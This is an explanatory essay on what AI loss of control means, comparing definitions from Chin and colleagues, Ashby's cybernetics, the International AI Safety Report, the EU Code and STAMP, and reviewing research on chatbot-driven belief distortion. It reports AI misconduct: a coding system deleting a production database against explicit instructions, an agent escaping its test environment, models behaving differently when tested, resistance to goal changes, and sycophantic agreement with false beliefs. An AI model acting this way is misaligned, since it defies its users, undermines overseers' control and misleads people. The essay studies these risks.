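# How AI systems can contribute to loss of control, and how people can keep it

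## What it means to be in control

Researchers, companies and governments discuss loss of control as a risk of artificial intelligence (AI). In its best-known form, a highly capable AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, and they cannot stop it. People can also lose control without such a system, for example when a firm hands so much work to software that its staff can no longer do it themselves. Or machines may take over people's roles in the economy and the state, so that people's decisions slowly stop mattering there, which researchers call gradual disempowerment. It is hard to say what these cases have in common without an account of what control is, and much of the literature lacks one.

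According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), people are in control if they can choose goals and reliably bring them about, as long as each goal is plausible to attain but "not a foregone conclusion". A goal here is a desired state of the world, or a set of states any of which would be acceptable. Many writers use "loss of control" more narrowly, to mean that people can no longer constrain an AI system. Under the broader definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it, if an AI system disrupts something they need to achieve their goals.

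### Setting goals and achieving them

Each condition in the definition excludes some cases. Nobody can plausibly travel faster than light, so nobody is in control of doing so. A person who buys a lottery ticket and wins gets what she wanted, but she has no honest way to repeat it, so her win doesn't meet the reliability condition. The sun will come up whatever anyone does, so humanity does not control the sunrise, even though people want it to happen and it reliably does.

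Chin and colleagues set no fixed threshold for "plausible" or "reliable", and leave both to depend on the goal-setter and the circumstances. A Moon landing was not plausible for most of history but was quite plausible by the middle of the twentieth century. An engineer may require a machine to run 95% of the time, while a traveller only expects to arrive unless something extraordinary happens. This flexibility lets the definition cover governments and artists as well as machines. It also means that two people can agree on every fact about a ministry's record and still disagree about whether the ministry is in control, because one of them demands a higher rate of success.

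Chin and colleagues distinguish between the entity, which sets the goals, and the system, which is whatever the entity uses to achieve them. This distinction replaces the picture of one party controlling another, which the word "control" also suggests. The entity and the system can overlap. In the Apollo programme, the United States government set the goal of putting a man on the Moon and was also part of the effort to achieve it, which involved up to 400,000 workers. Companies and research communities also count as entities if they behave as though they want things, and so can an AI agent, which is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction from people. An AI agent can therefore be both part of somebody's system and an entity in its own right.

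In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a textbook on the science of control and communication in animals and machines, Ashby (1956) distinguished the controller, who chooses the target, from the regulator, which keeps the outcome on target despite disturbances. If the regulator is perfect, the controller's choice alone determines the outcome.

### Four requirements in a heated office

Suppose a manager wants her office to stay at 20°C, give or take two degrees, and a blizzard is coming. Chin and colleagues name four things she needs.

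To be in control, a person has to be able to set a goal and change it. A thermostat can do neither; it has only the target someone gives it. Changing the goal matters when the original one becomes unreachable. If a boiler cannot warm a whole building, the manager can heat one floor and move everyone there, or send people home. Either way, she gives up the goal of heating the building for the more important one of keeping her staff safe and getting the work done. If she keeps trying to heat the whole building while people sit in their coats at 12°C, she achieves neither. A deadlocked parliament fails at an earlier stage, because it still has its powers but cannot set a goal on the issue that divides it.

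Control also requires a working control loop, in which someone or something repeatedly observes a situation, decides what to do and acts. In a heating system, a sensor reads the air temperature, the thermostat compares the reading with 20°C, and the boiler switches on or off. The next reading reflects the effect of that action. Any step can fail while the others work. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the aircraft crashed after the crew lost control. Before the *Challenger* launch in 1986, engineers correctly identified the danger that a rubber seal would fail in the cold, but NASA's managers decided to launch anyway.

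The office's heating system also needs enough capacity, meaning responses varied, fast and strong enough to handle changes in its environment. A boiler that copes with an ordinary January may not cope with a blizzard. Timing matters too, because a thermostat that takes one reading a year is useless even with a strong boiler. Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. If somebody has capped the boiler's output to save fuel, the office will be cold even though the boiler could have kept it warm.

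That cap also serves a goal, which is to stay within the manager's budget. Alignment is the degree to which pursuing one goal helps achieve another. On a mild day, it's possible to both save fuel and keep warm, but in a blizzard, saving fuel means getting cold. This conflict is easy to resolve because one person owns both goals and the boiler has no preference between them.

One could describe the same cold office as a shortage of capacity, a bad decision about the cap or a conflict of goals. Chin and colleagues accept this and use *Challenger* as an example. The seal lacked the capacity to withstand the cold, but the goal of launching on schedule also conflicted with the goal of launching safely. The four requirements are therefore more useful for asking questions about a failure than for classifying it.

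### What Ashby's law and the good regulator theorem prove

The requirement of capacity comes from Ashby, who called it the law of requisite variety. "Variety" is his word for the number of distinct possibilities. He presents the law as a game. The world picks a disturbance, the regulator sees it and picks a response, and a table fixes the outcome. A version for the office, with invented temperatures, looks like this:

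| Weather | Low heat | Medium heat | High heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20°C | 26°C | 32°C |
| Cold | 14°C | 20°C | 26°C |
| Blizzard | 8°C | 14°C | 20°C |

With three settings, the office can stay at 20°C in any of the three kinds of weather. Without high heat, it gets no warmer than 14°C in the blizzard. With only one setting, its temperature is different in each kind of weather.

Ashby's proof generalises this. He assumes that no response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances. The regulator therefore needs a different response to each disturbance to keep the outcome the same. Once it has used all its responses, the next disturbance forces a new outcome. With *r* disturbances and *c* responses, the number of different outcomes cannot fall below *r*/*c*. If variety, V, is measured as the logarithm of each number, this becomes V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses).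 For a given set of disturbances, only a larger range of responses can lower this minimum.

The limit applies to information as much as to strength, because a regulator cannot respond to what it has not detected. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers report to him, each sending 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day at two bits a letter. However many troops he commands, he receives only 576,000 bits a day, less than 6% of the ten million he would need for complete regulation.

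Ashby wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment". It follows from how entries can be arranged in a table, so no discovery can overturn it. For the same reason, it can't show what the table would contain for a real army, company or state. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, called it "a limited tautology" and warned that designers who treat it as an empirical truth may overlook other ways to control something. An online notebook page, *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, describes it as a very simple theorem with profound consequences. These views differ less than they seem to, because the law is true by arithmetic but still useful where someone can count the possible disturbances and responses.

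Variety is difficult to count. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a page of the Principia Cybernetica project, gives the example of a bacterium that finds food and avoids poison in a complex environment with only two actions, moving at random more or less quickly. Ashby's mathematics allows for such cases, because the lower limit drops by log *k* if *k* different disturbances lead to the same outcome anyway. But the result then depends heavily on *k*, and there is no obvious way to measure *k* for a city or an economy.

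Ashby applied the idea to politics once, writing that Hitler's control over Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power" and that the future would have to test whether this was true. The figure depends on counting Hitler alone as the regulator. If the party, the police and the ministries are included, the capacity for regulation becomes enormous, but his control then depends on whether all those officials pursue what he wants.

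The other classical result concerns the deciding step of the loop. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) proved a narrower claim than their title suggests. They showed that the simplest of the best-performing regulators gives one fixed response to each state of the system. If a regulator sometimes met the same state with two responses that led to different outcomes, shifting the odds towards whichever outcome was already likelier overall would make the results more predictable, so the regulator could not have been among the best. Every response that a best-performing regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so it can keep one and drop the rest. In the office, the "model" is a three-line rule: low heat when mild, medium when cold, high in a blizzard.

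Chin and colleagues take the theorem to mean that a decision-maker needs a good model of its environment, including its social structure and the later effects of its own actions. This is sensible advice, but it does not follow from the theorem. The boiler's rule contains nothing about why blizzards happen. Conant and Ashby also measure success by how little the outcomes vary, so a system that held the office at a steady 5°C would score perfectly. They accept that some regulators that are not models can be equally successful, though needlessly complicated. Their proof assumes that the system's states occur with fixed or slowly changing frequencies. This assumption is weakest for governments and companies, because people tend to change what they do once somebody starts to regulate them.

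### When the parts have goals of their own

A delivery company wants parcels to arrive on time and at a reasonable cost. Its system consists of trucks, depots, pay rules and drivers, and each driver is also an entity with wants of his own. The company sets the route, and the driver decides how to drive it. A manager could remove the limit on fuel whenever she liked, but nobody at head office can directly change what a driver wants.

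So the company works indirectly, through rules and incentives that make some choices more attractive than others. Its drivers don't have to share all its goals. Their goals need to align with the company's only where the two affect each other, so a driver's wish to learn the guitar in the evenings is irrelevant. If he drives off across the state line with the truck and its cargo, however, he has taken control of that delivery from the company.

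Incentives need a measure, and people can satisfy the measure without meeting the goal. Suppose the company pays a bonus for delivering every parcel in a day, and counts a parcel as delivered when the driver scans its barcode at the address. The driver could scan a parcel and keep it, and it would still count as delivered. Chin and colleagues point to a real case at the American bank Wells Fargo, which was accused of rewarding staff so heavily for extra accounts per customer that they opened numerous fake ones. Goals can also conflict between colleagues. If one manager dismisses people to cut costs while another hires to raise output, both serve a legitimate aim of the firm, but together they cause staff turnover.

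Tighter rules reduce capacity. If snow closes the road, a driver who may not leave the prescribed route cannot deliver anything. A driver with discretion can find another route, but he also has more freedom to suit himself. Chin and colleagues connect this trade-off with what the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci calls the control paradox: keeping control of a high-level goal may require giving up control at lower levels, as a shepherd moves a flock without directing each sheep. They support the trade-off with examples rather than a proof like Ashby's, and they grant that alignment sometimes calls for more capacity. A company still has to find the balance by trial and error.

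### Levels of goals and the loss of the *Titanic*

Chin and colleagues distinguish four levels of goals. At the top are ideals, the mission or ultimate reasons behind everything else. Strategic goals are long-term and abstract, and it is hard to tell early on whether they are going wrong. Tactical goals are better defined and support the strategic ones. Operational goals are routine steps whose success anyone can check. A delivery company might have the ideal of serving remote towns, the strategic goal of expanding into a new region, the tactical goal of opening a depot there, and the operational goal of loading a truck by six o'clock.

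The level of a decision depends on whose perspective we take. Hiring one driver is operational for the company, but taking the job may be a strategic decision for the driver. The level can also change with events. A famine, for example, can turn finding food from a daily errand into the goal that overrides all others. A statement that someone has lost control is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who has lost it and at what level.

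Failures at a low level often don't spread to higher ones. If a truck skids, the driver can recover and still deliver the parcels. If one truck crashes, the company can send another, but if an earthquake stops most of its drivers, the company can no longer deliver on time. Chin and colleagues use the *Titanic* as an example of a failure that spread all the way to the highest level.

The Titanic had watertight compartments so that she could stay afloat if some were damaged. The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry reported in its *Description of the Damage to the Ship and its Gradual Final Effect* that she could float with any two adjoining compartments open to the sea. Even with the four forward compartments flooded, water would not have reached the ones behind. Chin and colleagues write that the iceberg ruptured five compartments, while the Inquiry found six open to the sea. Either was too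 many, and the ship sank. With enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, the loss could have ended there, and the passengers would probably have reached New York late and cold. Instead, well over half of them died, as did the captain. Some survivors lost their belongings and their schedule but kept their highest goals, staying alive and getting to America.

The inquiry's chapter on the *Board of Trade's Administration* judged the Titanic well built for "the contingencies which she was intended to meet". Ashby's law makes such capacity a requirement of control, but designers match it to the disturbances they expect, and the ship met a different one. Lord Mersey (1912), in the *Report of the Court*, attributed the collision to excessive speed, which was a decision. More bulkheads or a lower speed might each have changed the outcome.

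### Two objections

Some theorists deny that anyone can control a society. Steven Watson and Erik Brezovec (2025), in *Autopoietic programs in an autopoietic ecology*, build on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann and treat social systems as self-reproducing. According to the summary by Chin and colleagues, they hold that an outsider cannot instruct such a system but only "perturb" it, and that the system responds by its own logic. They compare political systems to turbulent ecologies, prone to sudden shifts, and call control a collapsing fantasy. They recommend "attunement" instead: watching how a system operates and intervening in ways it can absorb.

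Chin and colleagues reply that attunement looks much like what they mean by control, since the delivery company also observes its drivers and shapes their conditions without dictating every move. They conclude that the disagreement is largely one of framing, with one side stressing the limits on outsiders and the other the influence that remains. Their reply is persuasive against the idea that control must mean command, but their definition still requires that goals come about *reliably*. If societies are as turbulent as Watson and Brezovec believe, gentle and well-informed interventions will fail too, and by Chin and colleagues' own definition, nobody will control the large social goals. How often such interventions work has to be settled by evidence, and the answer will differ between a vaccination campaign and a constitution.

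In *A new control problem?*, the philosopher Nyholm (2022) doubts that having control is always good. He agrees that control comes in degrees and has several dimensions: whether a thing does what a person wants, whether the person understands it and can monitor, change or stop it, and how precisely they can intervene. Different people may have different parts of this control. But its value depends on who controls whom. Many philosophers regard self-control as good in itself, as part of virtue or autonomy. Control over another adult is usually bad in itself, with slavery as the extreme. Nyholm thinks robots are unlikely to become persons, but he argues that wanting complete control over a robot that looks and acts like a human being can still symbolize an ugly wish to control people. He would prefer AI systems that extend their users' agency, so that controlling them is a form of self-control.

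Complete control can also be dangerous. Nyholm borrows an example from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in which a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop in the middle of a highway and the car obeys. The passenger has full control of an operational goal but puts the higher-level goal of arriving alive at risk.

Chin and colleagues answer that their account requires only that people keep the ability to set and achieve the goals they care about, not that they control AI systems. This answers Nyholm's point about robots but not his point about persons, because people exercise much of their control through other people. In one of the paper's examples, a delivery company introduces routing and payment algorithms that tie drivers' pay to the number of items delivered, and the drivers form a union to regain some freedom in how they work. The company had gained control at the drivers'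 expense. Under the paper's definition, control is an ability, regardless of who has it or what they want it for. A dictator whose police reliably do what he asks is therefore in control, while his subjects have much less control over their own lives.

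## Competing definitions of loss of control

Governments and AI companies mostly use "loss of control" in the narrower sense, to mean that people can no longer constrain an AI system. Their definitions differ on how bad an event has to be to count, and under some of them loss of control has already happened.

### Definitions about the AI system

The best-known definition comes from the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by experts from many countries. It sets two conditions: at least one general-purpose AI system is no longer under anybody's control, and people have "no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition changed the second condition so that regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible", as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026).

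The new wording covers a system that people could bring back under control only at enormous expense. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) had asked whether the old wording did. The change also creates a difficulty. Suppose engineers have no idea on Monday how to stop a runaway system, then find a cheap fix on Tuesday. The 2025 wording arguably applied on Monday, because they had no clear path to regaining control. Under the 2026 wording they had never lost control, but nobody could have known that on Monday, when they had to decide how to respond.

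The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, defines loss of control more broadly, so that the loss need not be permanent or catastrophic. It describes the risk as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025). The Code also lists possible causes, including deception, self-replication and a model's resistance to having its goals changed.

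Stix and colleagues applied the definitions in the Code and the 2025 Report to a real case, in which a coding system wiped a production database after users had explicitly told it to change nothing. The Code's definition arguably covers the event because the users could not reliably direct the system, but the Report's does not because regaining control was simple. Stix and colleagues take the "or" in the Code's definition to mean that losing any one of the three abilities is enough. If people must lose all three, the Code's definition does not cover the case, because the users could still shut the system down.

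These differences affect how many cases there are to count. According to Computer Weekly, the 2026 Report judged that AI systems were not yet capable of creating loss-of-control scenarios. *Signals in the Noise*, published by Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues in June 2026, states that nobody had confirmed a real-world loss-of-control incident. It also states that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's Loss of Control Observatory had documented hundreds of real-world incidents. The Observatory finds these by searching user-shared conversations for signs of deception and similar behaviour. Both statements can be true because the Observatory includes possible precursors, not only systems that have escaped everyone's control.

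The 2025 Singapore Consensus, an international agreement on research priorities, defined loss of control in nearly the same words as that year's Report. The July 2026 edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, has a separate section on assessing the risk. A bill by the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is much broader. Its list of loss-of-control scenarios begins with a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", a description that fits many ordinary software faults. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies the term when developers can no longer "reliably predict or steer" a system's behaviour. Prediction is an awkward test, because the makers of a strong chess program have not lost control of it even though they cannot predict its moves. If they could,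 they would play as well as it does.

The 2025 Report also distinguished active from passive loss of control. In active cases, AI systems get around human oversight or oppose it. In passive cases, people delegate important decisions because they trust the systems or fear falling behind competitors, until the decisions become too complex or opaque to oversee. Bollinger and colleagues describe how this can happen without the AI evading oversight. As an agent proves useful, its operators check its work less critically, lose track of what it has done and hand over authority they never intended to give. Passive cases fit the Report's definition less easily than active ones, because the off switch may still work even though nobody understands the system well enough to know when to use it.

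### Severity and persistence

Stix and colleagues tried to organize these definitions by examining the scenarios researchers describe. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of the definitions in the Code, the 2025 Report, the 2025 Singapore Consensus and the Senate bill. Twelve were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage.

They rank events on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing further harm and to interrupt the harmful process it has already started. This gives three degrees:

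- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe as possible and permanent, as human extinction would be.

Stix and colleagues draw the line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage. They started with a 2011 assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted that figure for inflation. They place extinction at $550 trillion. On their logarithmic scale from 0 to 100, $1.4 billion is 62.

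The graph's two axes are severity and persistence, but Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of economic damage for both, so each scenario has the same score on each axis. The graph cannot distinguish a brief disaster from a minor harm that never ends. The least costly of the twelve scenarios cost $30 billion, so none of them was a Deviation. Four ended in extinction. Stix and colleagues also left out gradual disempowerment because they considered it too uncertain for their method, so their scale is better suited to emergencies than to slow losses. The scale does let officials discuss a wiped database and human extinction as different kinds of event.

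### The systems-engineering view

Safety engineers define the problem differently, using a model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In this model, a system is safe while it stays within limits called safety constraints. A controller acts to keep the system within those limits, and has lost control if the system ends up outside them.

Barrett and colleagues apply this to AI using STAMP's method of analysis, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then map who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback that controller receives. Finally, they identify control actions that would be unsafe and work out how each could happen. The method can find dangers that a search for broken parts would miss, because an AI system may work as its developers trained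 it to and still create a hazard in combination with its surroundings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists STPA among methods for analysing AI risks.

The result depends on which constraints the analysts choose. If a hospital's only constraint is that its scheduling software must not double-book operating theatres, the analysis will not show that its surgeons are losing their skills. Barrett and colleagues also limit their work to a simple setup with one controller. They have not yet fully addressed systems with several AI agents, systems that modify their own training, or systems with no single controller. They leave alignment aside and call it an open question whether the method would work for AI of human-level or greater general ability. Many writers who use the narrow definitions worry most about these cases.

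### Controlling AI and controlling what people care about

Chin and colleagues object that most of this literature is about controlling AI systems, when people ultimately want to keep control of things such as their food supply, their friendships and the quality of the services they use. Power over one's surroundings helps but is not enough. In their example, a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook will still go hungry.

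People can lose control of a harmless AI system. Suppose someone releases a small AI program that writes harmless poems and posts them online, and it runs on thousands of computers around the world, so nobody can change it or shut it down. This meets the Code's definition of loss of control, even if that definition requires people to lose all three abilities. It also meets the 2026 Report's definition, because tracking down every copy would be extremely costly. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* argues that the 2026 definition suits emergency planning because it covers only catastrophic or existential risks. The poetry program is a counterexample, because the definition requires regaining control to be extremely costly but doesn't require any minimum level of harm.

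Conversely, people can lose control of something without any AI system gaining control. Chin and colleagues point out that AI has made fake evidence cheap to produce, while courts still find it expensive to check. Suppose that so many people submit fakes that judges can no longer reach sound verdicts in a reasonable time. Each of these people has full control of the AI tool, which makes what they ask for and stops when they close it, but the court has lost control of something that matters a great deal.

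Chin and colleagues also describe Bales's (2024) distinction between three ways AI could disempower people. AI systems could exercise power over people (domination), undermine their power to get what they want (incapacitation), or play the key role in determining humanity's future (disenfranchisement). Only domination requires AI systems to rule over anyone. The court, for example, is a small case of incapacitation.

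The broad definition still covers an AI system that nobody can constrain, which is the scenario that most worries people who use the narrow definitions. Chin and colleagues treat such a system as an extreme disturbance in people's environment, one that exceeds people's capacity to respond. This explains why people would lose control but not why an AI system would start to act against them. The narrower literature is more useful for that question.

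### Five hard cases

A reasonable reading of each definition gives the following answers to the question of whether someone has lost control.

| Case | Safety Report, 2026 | EU Code | Severity and persistence | Systems engineering | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A traveller misses a train | No | No | No | No | Yes, at a low level |
| An AI agent leaves its test environment and engineers stop it | No, if stopping it was cheap | Yes, if losing one ability is enough | Deviation, if it did little harm | Yes, if staying inside was a safety constraint | Yes, over containing the agent |
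| Hospital staff can no longer work without a reliable AI tool | No | No | No, unless the tool fails | Depends on the constraints | Only over care during an outage |
| Fake evidence swamps a court | No | No | No | Yes, if analysts treat the court as the system | Yes |
| A society is content with goals an AI chose for it | Depends on whether people could still rein in the AI | Depends on whether people could still change the AI | Outside its scope | Not yet covered | Depends on whether people could still choose other goals |

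A narrow definition can miss cases like the agent that leaves its test environment. The engineers stopped it, so the incident does not count as loss of control under the Report's definition. But they now know that their barriers can fail, and they cannot assume they would stop the next agent as easily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly recognise some tasks as tests and may behave differently in real use.

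In the hospital, the AI tool does what the staff want and anyone can switch it off, but doing so would halt treatment. The staff's ability to shut it down satisfies the Code, but they could hardly ever use that ability. Chin and colleagues give a more precise answer, because on their account someone can be in control of one goal and not of another. The hospital is in control of treating its patients while the tool works, because it treats them reliably, but loses that control during an outage. Whether this is a bad trade-off depends on how often the tool fails and what happens to patients when it does.

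The contented society is the hardest case for the broad definition. Its people reliably get what they want, but they may not be setting their own goals. By one test, they are still in control if they could adopt other goals and pursue them successfully, however they came by their present ones. But an AI system that had shaped their wishes might also have made them unlikely ever to change their minds. Chin and colleagues worry that recommendation algorithms could make humanity's goals drift from the ideals it "would actually choose". That standard works as long as people keep some higher ideals by which to judge their new goals. If those ideals have changed too, the definition can't distinguish an AI system's influence from an ordinary change of mind.

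### Can a definition that covers missed trains guide policy?

Policymakers need to know which events call for an emergency response. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers of advanced AI must report. If the term covered every failure to achieve a goal, the reports would be useless. Stix and colleagues fear that loose definitions will lead people to raise alarms over minor events, making the public sceptical of the real threat and early warnings harder to recognise. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* similarly defends a narrow definition, accepting that other scenarios are concerning but arguing that catastrophic ones need different treatment and more urgency.

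Chin and colleagues accept that on their definition people lose control all the time, and they give missed trains, damaged goods and lost elections as examples. They argue that these events differ in the level of the goal at stake and in whether people can recover. A tourist stuck in traffic on the way to the airport can book a later flight and save most of the holiday, but one who insists on travelling into extreme weather may endanger his life. Their aim is to build systems in which failures die down instead of growing. They compare this to Lyapunov stability, a mathematical property of systems that stay close to a resting state after a small push.

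This answers the objection that the broad definition treats all failures alike, but it does not give officials a rule to apply. A reporting law would still have to specify which goals matter and how hard recovery must be, and Chin and colleagues provide no measure of either. Adding one would produce something close to the severity and persistence that Stix and colleagues use. A narrow definition is better for deciding when to sound an alarm, but it would leave the hospital and the court out of anyone's reports, although both could do serious harm while every AI system involved followed its instructions. The broad definition is better for finding such weaknesses before they cause an emergency.

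### Did people ever have control?

The engineer Edward Lee (2021) rejects the question in the title of *Are We Losing Control?*: "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have." He thinks technology develops more like a species, and that people are wrong to see it as the product of deliberate design. He quotes the French philosopher Alain on the fishing boats of Brittany. Builders copy each boat from another, and badly made boats sink before anyone can copy them, so the sea shapes the boats. Lee argues that programmers similarly introduce variations, and users and the surrounding culture determine which survive. Technology also changes its users, who then change the technology. He blames this process for the failure of privacy laws, which constrain companies while users keep giving their privacy away. Lee (2024), in *Are We In Control?*, adds that even if every deliberate design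 decision were ethical, we would have little assurance against bad outcomes.

Lee's argument is about control over the course of technology and doesn't apply to smaller kinds of control. A hospital that could once treat its patients without an AI tool, and now cannot, has lost control it really had. Lee also calls it "patently absurd" that billions of people could collectively control anything. Chin and colleagues offer the ozone layer as a counterexample. Scientists detected that chemicals called CFCs were thinning the layer, governments agreed to ban them, and the layer began to recover.

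Lee still wants governments to nudge technology and culture with incentives, penalties and education, and he writes that gentle nudging can redirect even a supertanker. This is close to the "attunement" that Watson and Brezovec recommend, and Chin and colleagues' reply to them also applies to Lee's proposal, since nudging that works reliably is a kind of control. The phase-out of CFCs to protect the ozone layer shows that people can change the course of a technology worldwide, but CFCs were a few chemicals with one well-understood effect, and AI has far more uses and far more people who want to keep using it.

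## How AI changes the goals people and organisations set

Lee's point that technology changes its users matters most for goals, because control begins with choosing them. AI can help people choose. Chin and colleagues give the example of a navigation system that detects a closed road and offers the driver another route. In another of their examples, a small manufacturer can now plan to put animated instructions on its website because AI makes them affordable. But AI can also lead people to set worse goals, and this is easy to miss because people may pursue a bad goal very competently.

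### Three ways goal-setting fails

Sometimes a person or group cannot set goals at all. Death is the extreme case, and OpenAI faces wrongful-death lawsuits alleging that its chatbot ChatGPT encouraged users to take their own lives. A group can also lose this ability temporarily. If a faulty AI system stops the trains or cuts off the internet, a government or company board may be unable to meet.

People may also set goals that they cannot reach or that defeat their other goals. Chin and colleagues warn that AI tools can give people a "false sense of productivity", so that they plan more than they can do. Even a realistic plan can become unrealistic if the tool changes. In early 2026 Stella Laurenzo, AI director at the chipmaker AMD, complained about an update to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. She wrote that her team was putting in the same effort, but the model made 80 times as many requests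 and produced worse results. A team that had based its targets on the older version would have missed them.

Finally, people's goals can shift away from what they would endorse on reflection. Chin and colleagues describe someone who watches extreme content online until he quits his job and joins an extremist group. He may still want a fair and peaceful society, but his new goals no longer serve that aim. Such shifts don't require AI. Chin and colleagues also mention research communities that stopped aiming to publish good work and began aiming to publish as much as possible.

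### When is a changed goal still one's own?

People often change their goals because someone has convinced them to. A smoker who decides to quit after a doctor shows her a scan of her lungs has not lost control, even though the doctor prompted her new goal. People may never find out that their beliefs are distorted, so a lack of regret doesn't show that an influence was harmless.

A better test is whether the influence would have pushed the person in a different direction if the facts, or the person's own values, had been different. The doctor would have given other advice if the scan had been clear. A chatbot that agrees with whatever its user believes would have agreed with the opposite belief too. The test also allows for changes of mind that involve no argument or weighing of reasons, as when a man cares less about his career after his daughter is born. His priorities have changed in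 response to something real in his life.

Relationship advice is a hard case for this test. Suppose a woman spends weeks telling a chatbot about quarrels with her husband. The chatbot calls him manipulative and tells her to leave. She does, and a year later, on reflection, she is glad she did. If he was manipulative, the chatbot told her the truth. But it had heard only her side, and it might have said the same about a decent husband after a bad week. By this test the advice was a bad influence even though it turned out well, because she could not have relied on the chatbot to be right. Her later approval is also weak evidence that the advice was good, since she may have spent the year seeing her marriage in the chatbot's terms.

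Many friends would fail the same test, but a popular AI model can mislead millions of people with the same slant, far more than a biased friend would. The test is also hard to apply because it depends on what an adviser would have said in other circumstances, which a single conversation rarely reveals. Researchers who study real conversations therefore mostly measure the risk of distortion.

### Distorted beliefs, judgements and actions in 1.5 million conversations

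*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence on this risk. It analyses 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic. The paper defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentic to their values, or their actions conflict with those values. Values here are guiding principles that apply across many situations, not passing preferences.

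For example, someone may be deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system might distort her beliefs by convincing her that the forest is only scrubland, or her value judgement by pressuring her to rank economic needs above the wildlife she cares about. It might also distort her actions if she asks it to draft a public comment and submits a text that misstates her position.

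Sharma and colleagues used AI models to rate each conversation's potential for these distortions as none, mild, moderate or severe. They also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

| Type of distortion | When the potential arises | Severe potential, share of conversations | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
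| Belief | The AI confirms or invents false claims | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | The user leaves moral judgements to the AI | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Action | The user leaves value-laden decisions or messages to the AI | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

These percentages are small, but Sharma and colleagues estimate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs. The risk also depends heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software development, which made up around 40% of all use.

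False beliefs mostly came from users. The AI seldom made things up, but it agreed with these beliefs, sometimes with words such as "CONFIRMED". Users then built on that agreement, and most of these conversations escalated. Users also asked for moral verdicts and ready-made messages, and usually accepted what they got. Some sent AI-written messages to partners or relatives and immediately regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

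"Potential" is a much weaker claim than harm. Sharma and colleagues compare it to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicine and shapes how she understands her own health. The doctor could disempower her, but a good one does not. The 0.076% is therefore not a rate of harm, and many of those users may have ignored what the AI told them. But the signs of actual distortion probably undercount it, because someone who follows bad advice may not come back and report the result. Sharma and colleagues saw each conversation in isolation and could not know what the same people would have believed or done without Claude. Other chatbots may have quite different rates.

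The ratings are also imprecise. More than 95% of those that people checked were within one level of the human rating, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A classifier that rated every conversation mild would meet it for all conversations that people had rated none, mild or moderate.

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. Conversations on high-risk subjects became more common, but this does not fully explain the trend, because the share also rose within those subjects. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it was gradual. Vulnerable people may also have become more likely to leave ratings or more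 willing to confide in a chatbot, and the data are not enough to separate these explanations.

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with potential for any of the three distortions, and to those with signs that the user had adopted a false belief. Their ratings were far below average where there were signs of distorted judgements or actions, which often included regret. People apparently notice that a message was not really theirs more easily than they notice that a belief is false. This matters because companies commonly use people's ratings to train chatbots.

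### Sycophancy and AI-related delusions

Researchers call an AI model sycophantic if it puts agreement or flattery ahead of accuracy. In a study of real conflicts between people, cited by Sharma and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that talking to a sycophantic model made participants less willing to repair the relationship. In the example of the unhappy wife, such a model would make reconciliation less likely whether or not her husband deserved it. Sharma and colleagues also cite two randomised trials of longer AI use, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues (both 2025). Neither found a discernible long-term benefit to people's psychological or social well-being. The title of Luettgau and colleagues' paper states that people "readily follow personal advice from AI".

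The most alarming reports concern delusions. Chin and colleagues list accounts of marriages that broke down after one partner had long exchanges with a chatbot, and of people with no history of mental illness who entered psychiatric care after only 12 weeks of use. They also describe Jaswant Singh Chail, who took a crossbow to the Queen's residence in 2021, intending to kill her, after an AI companion encouraged him.

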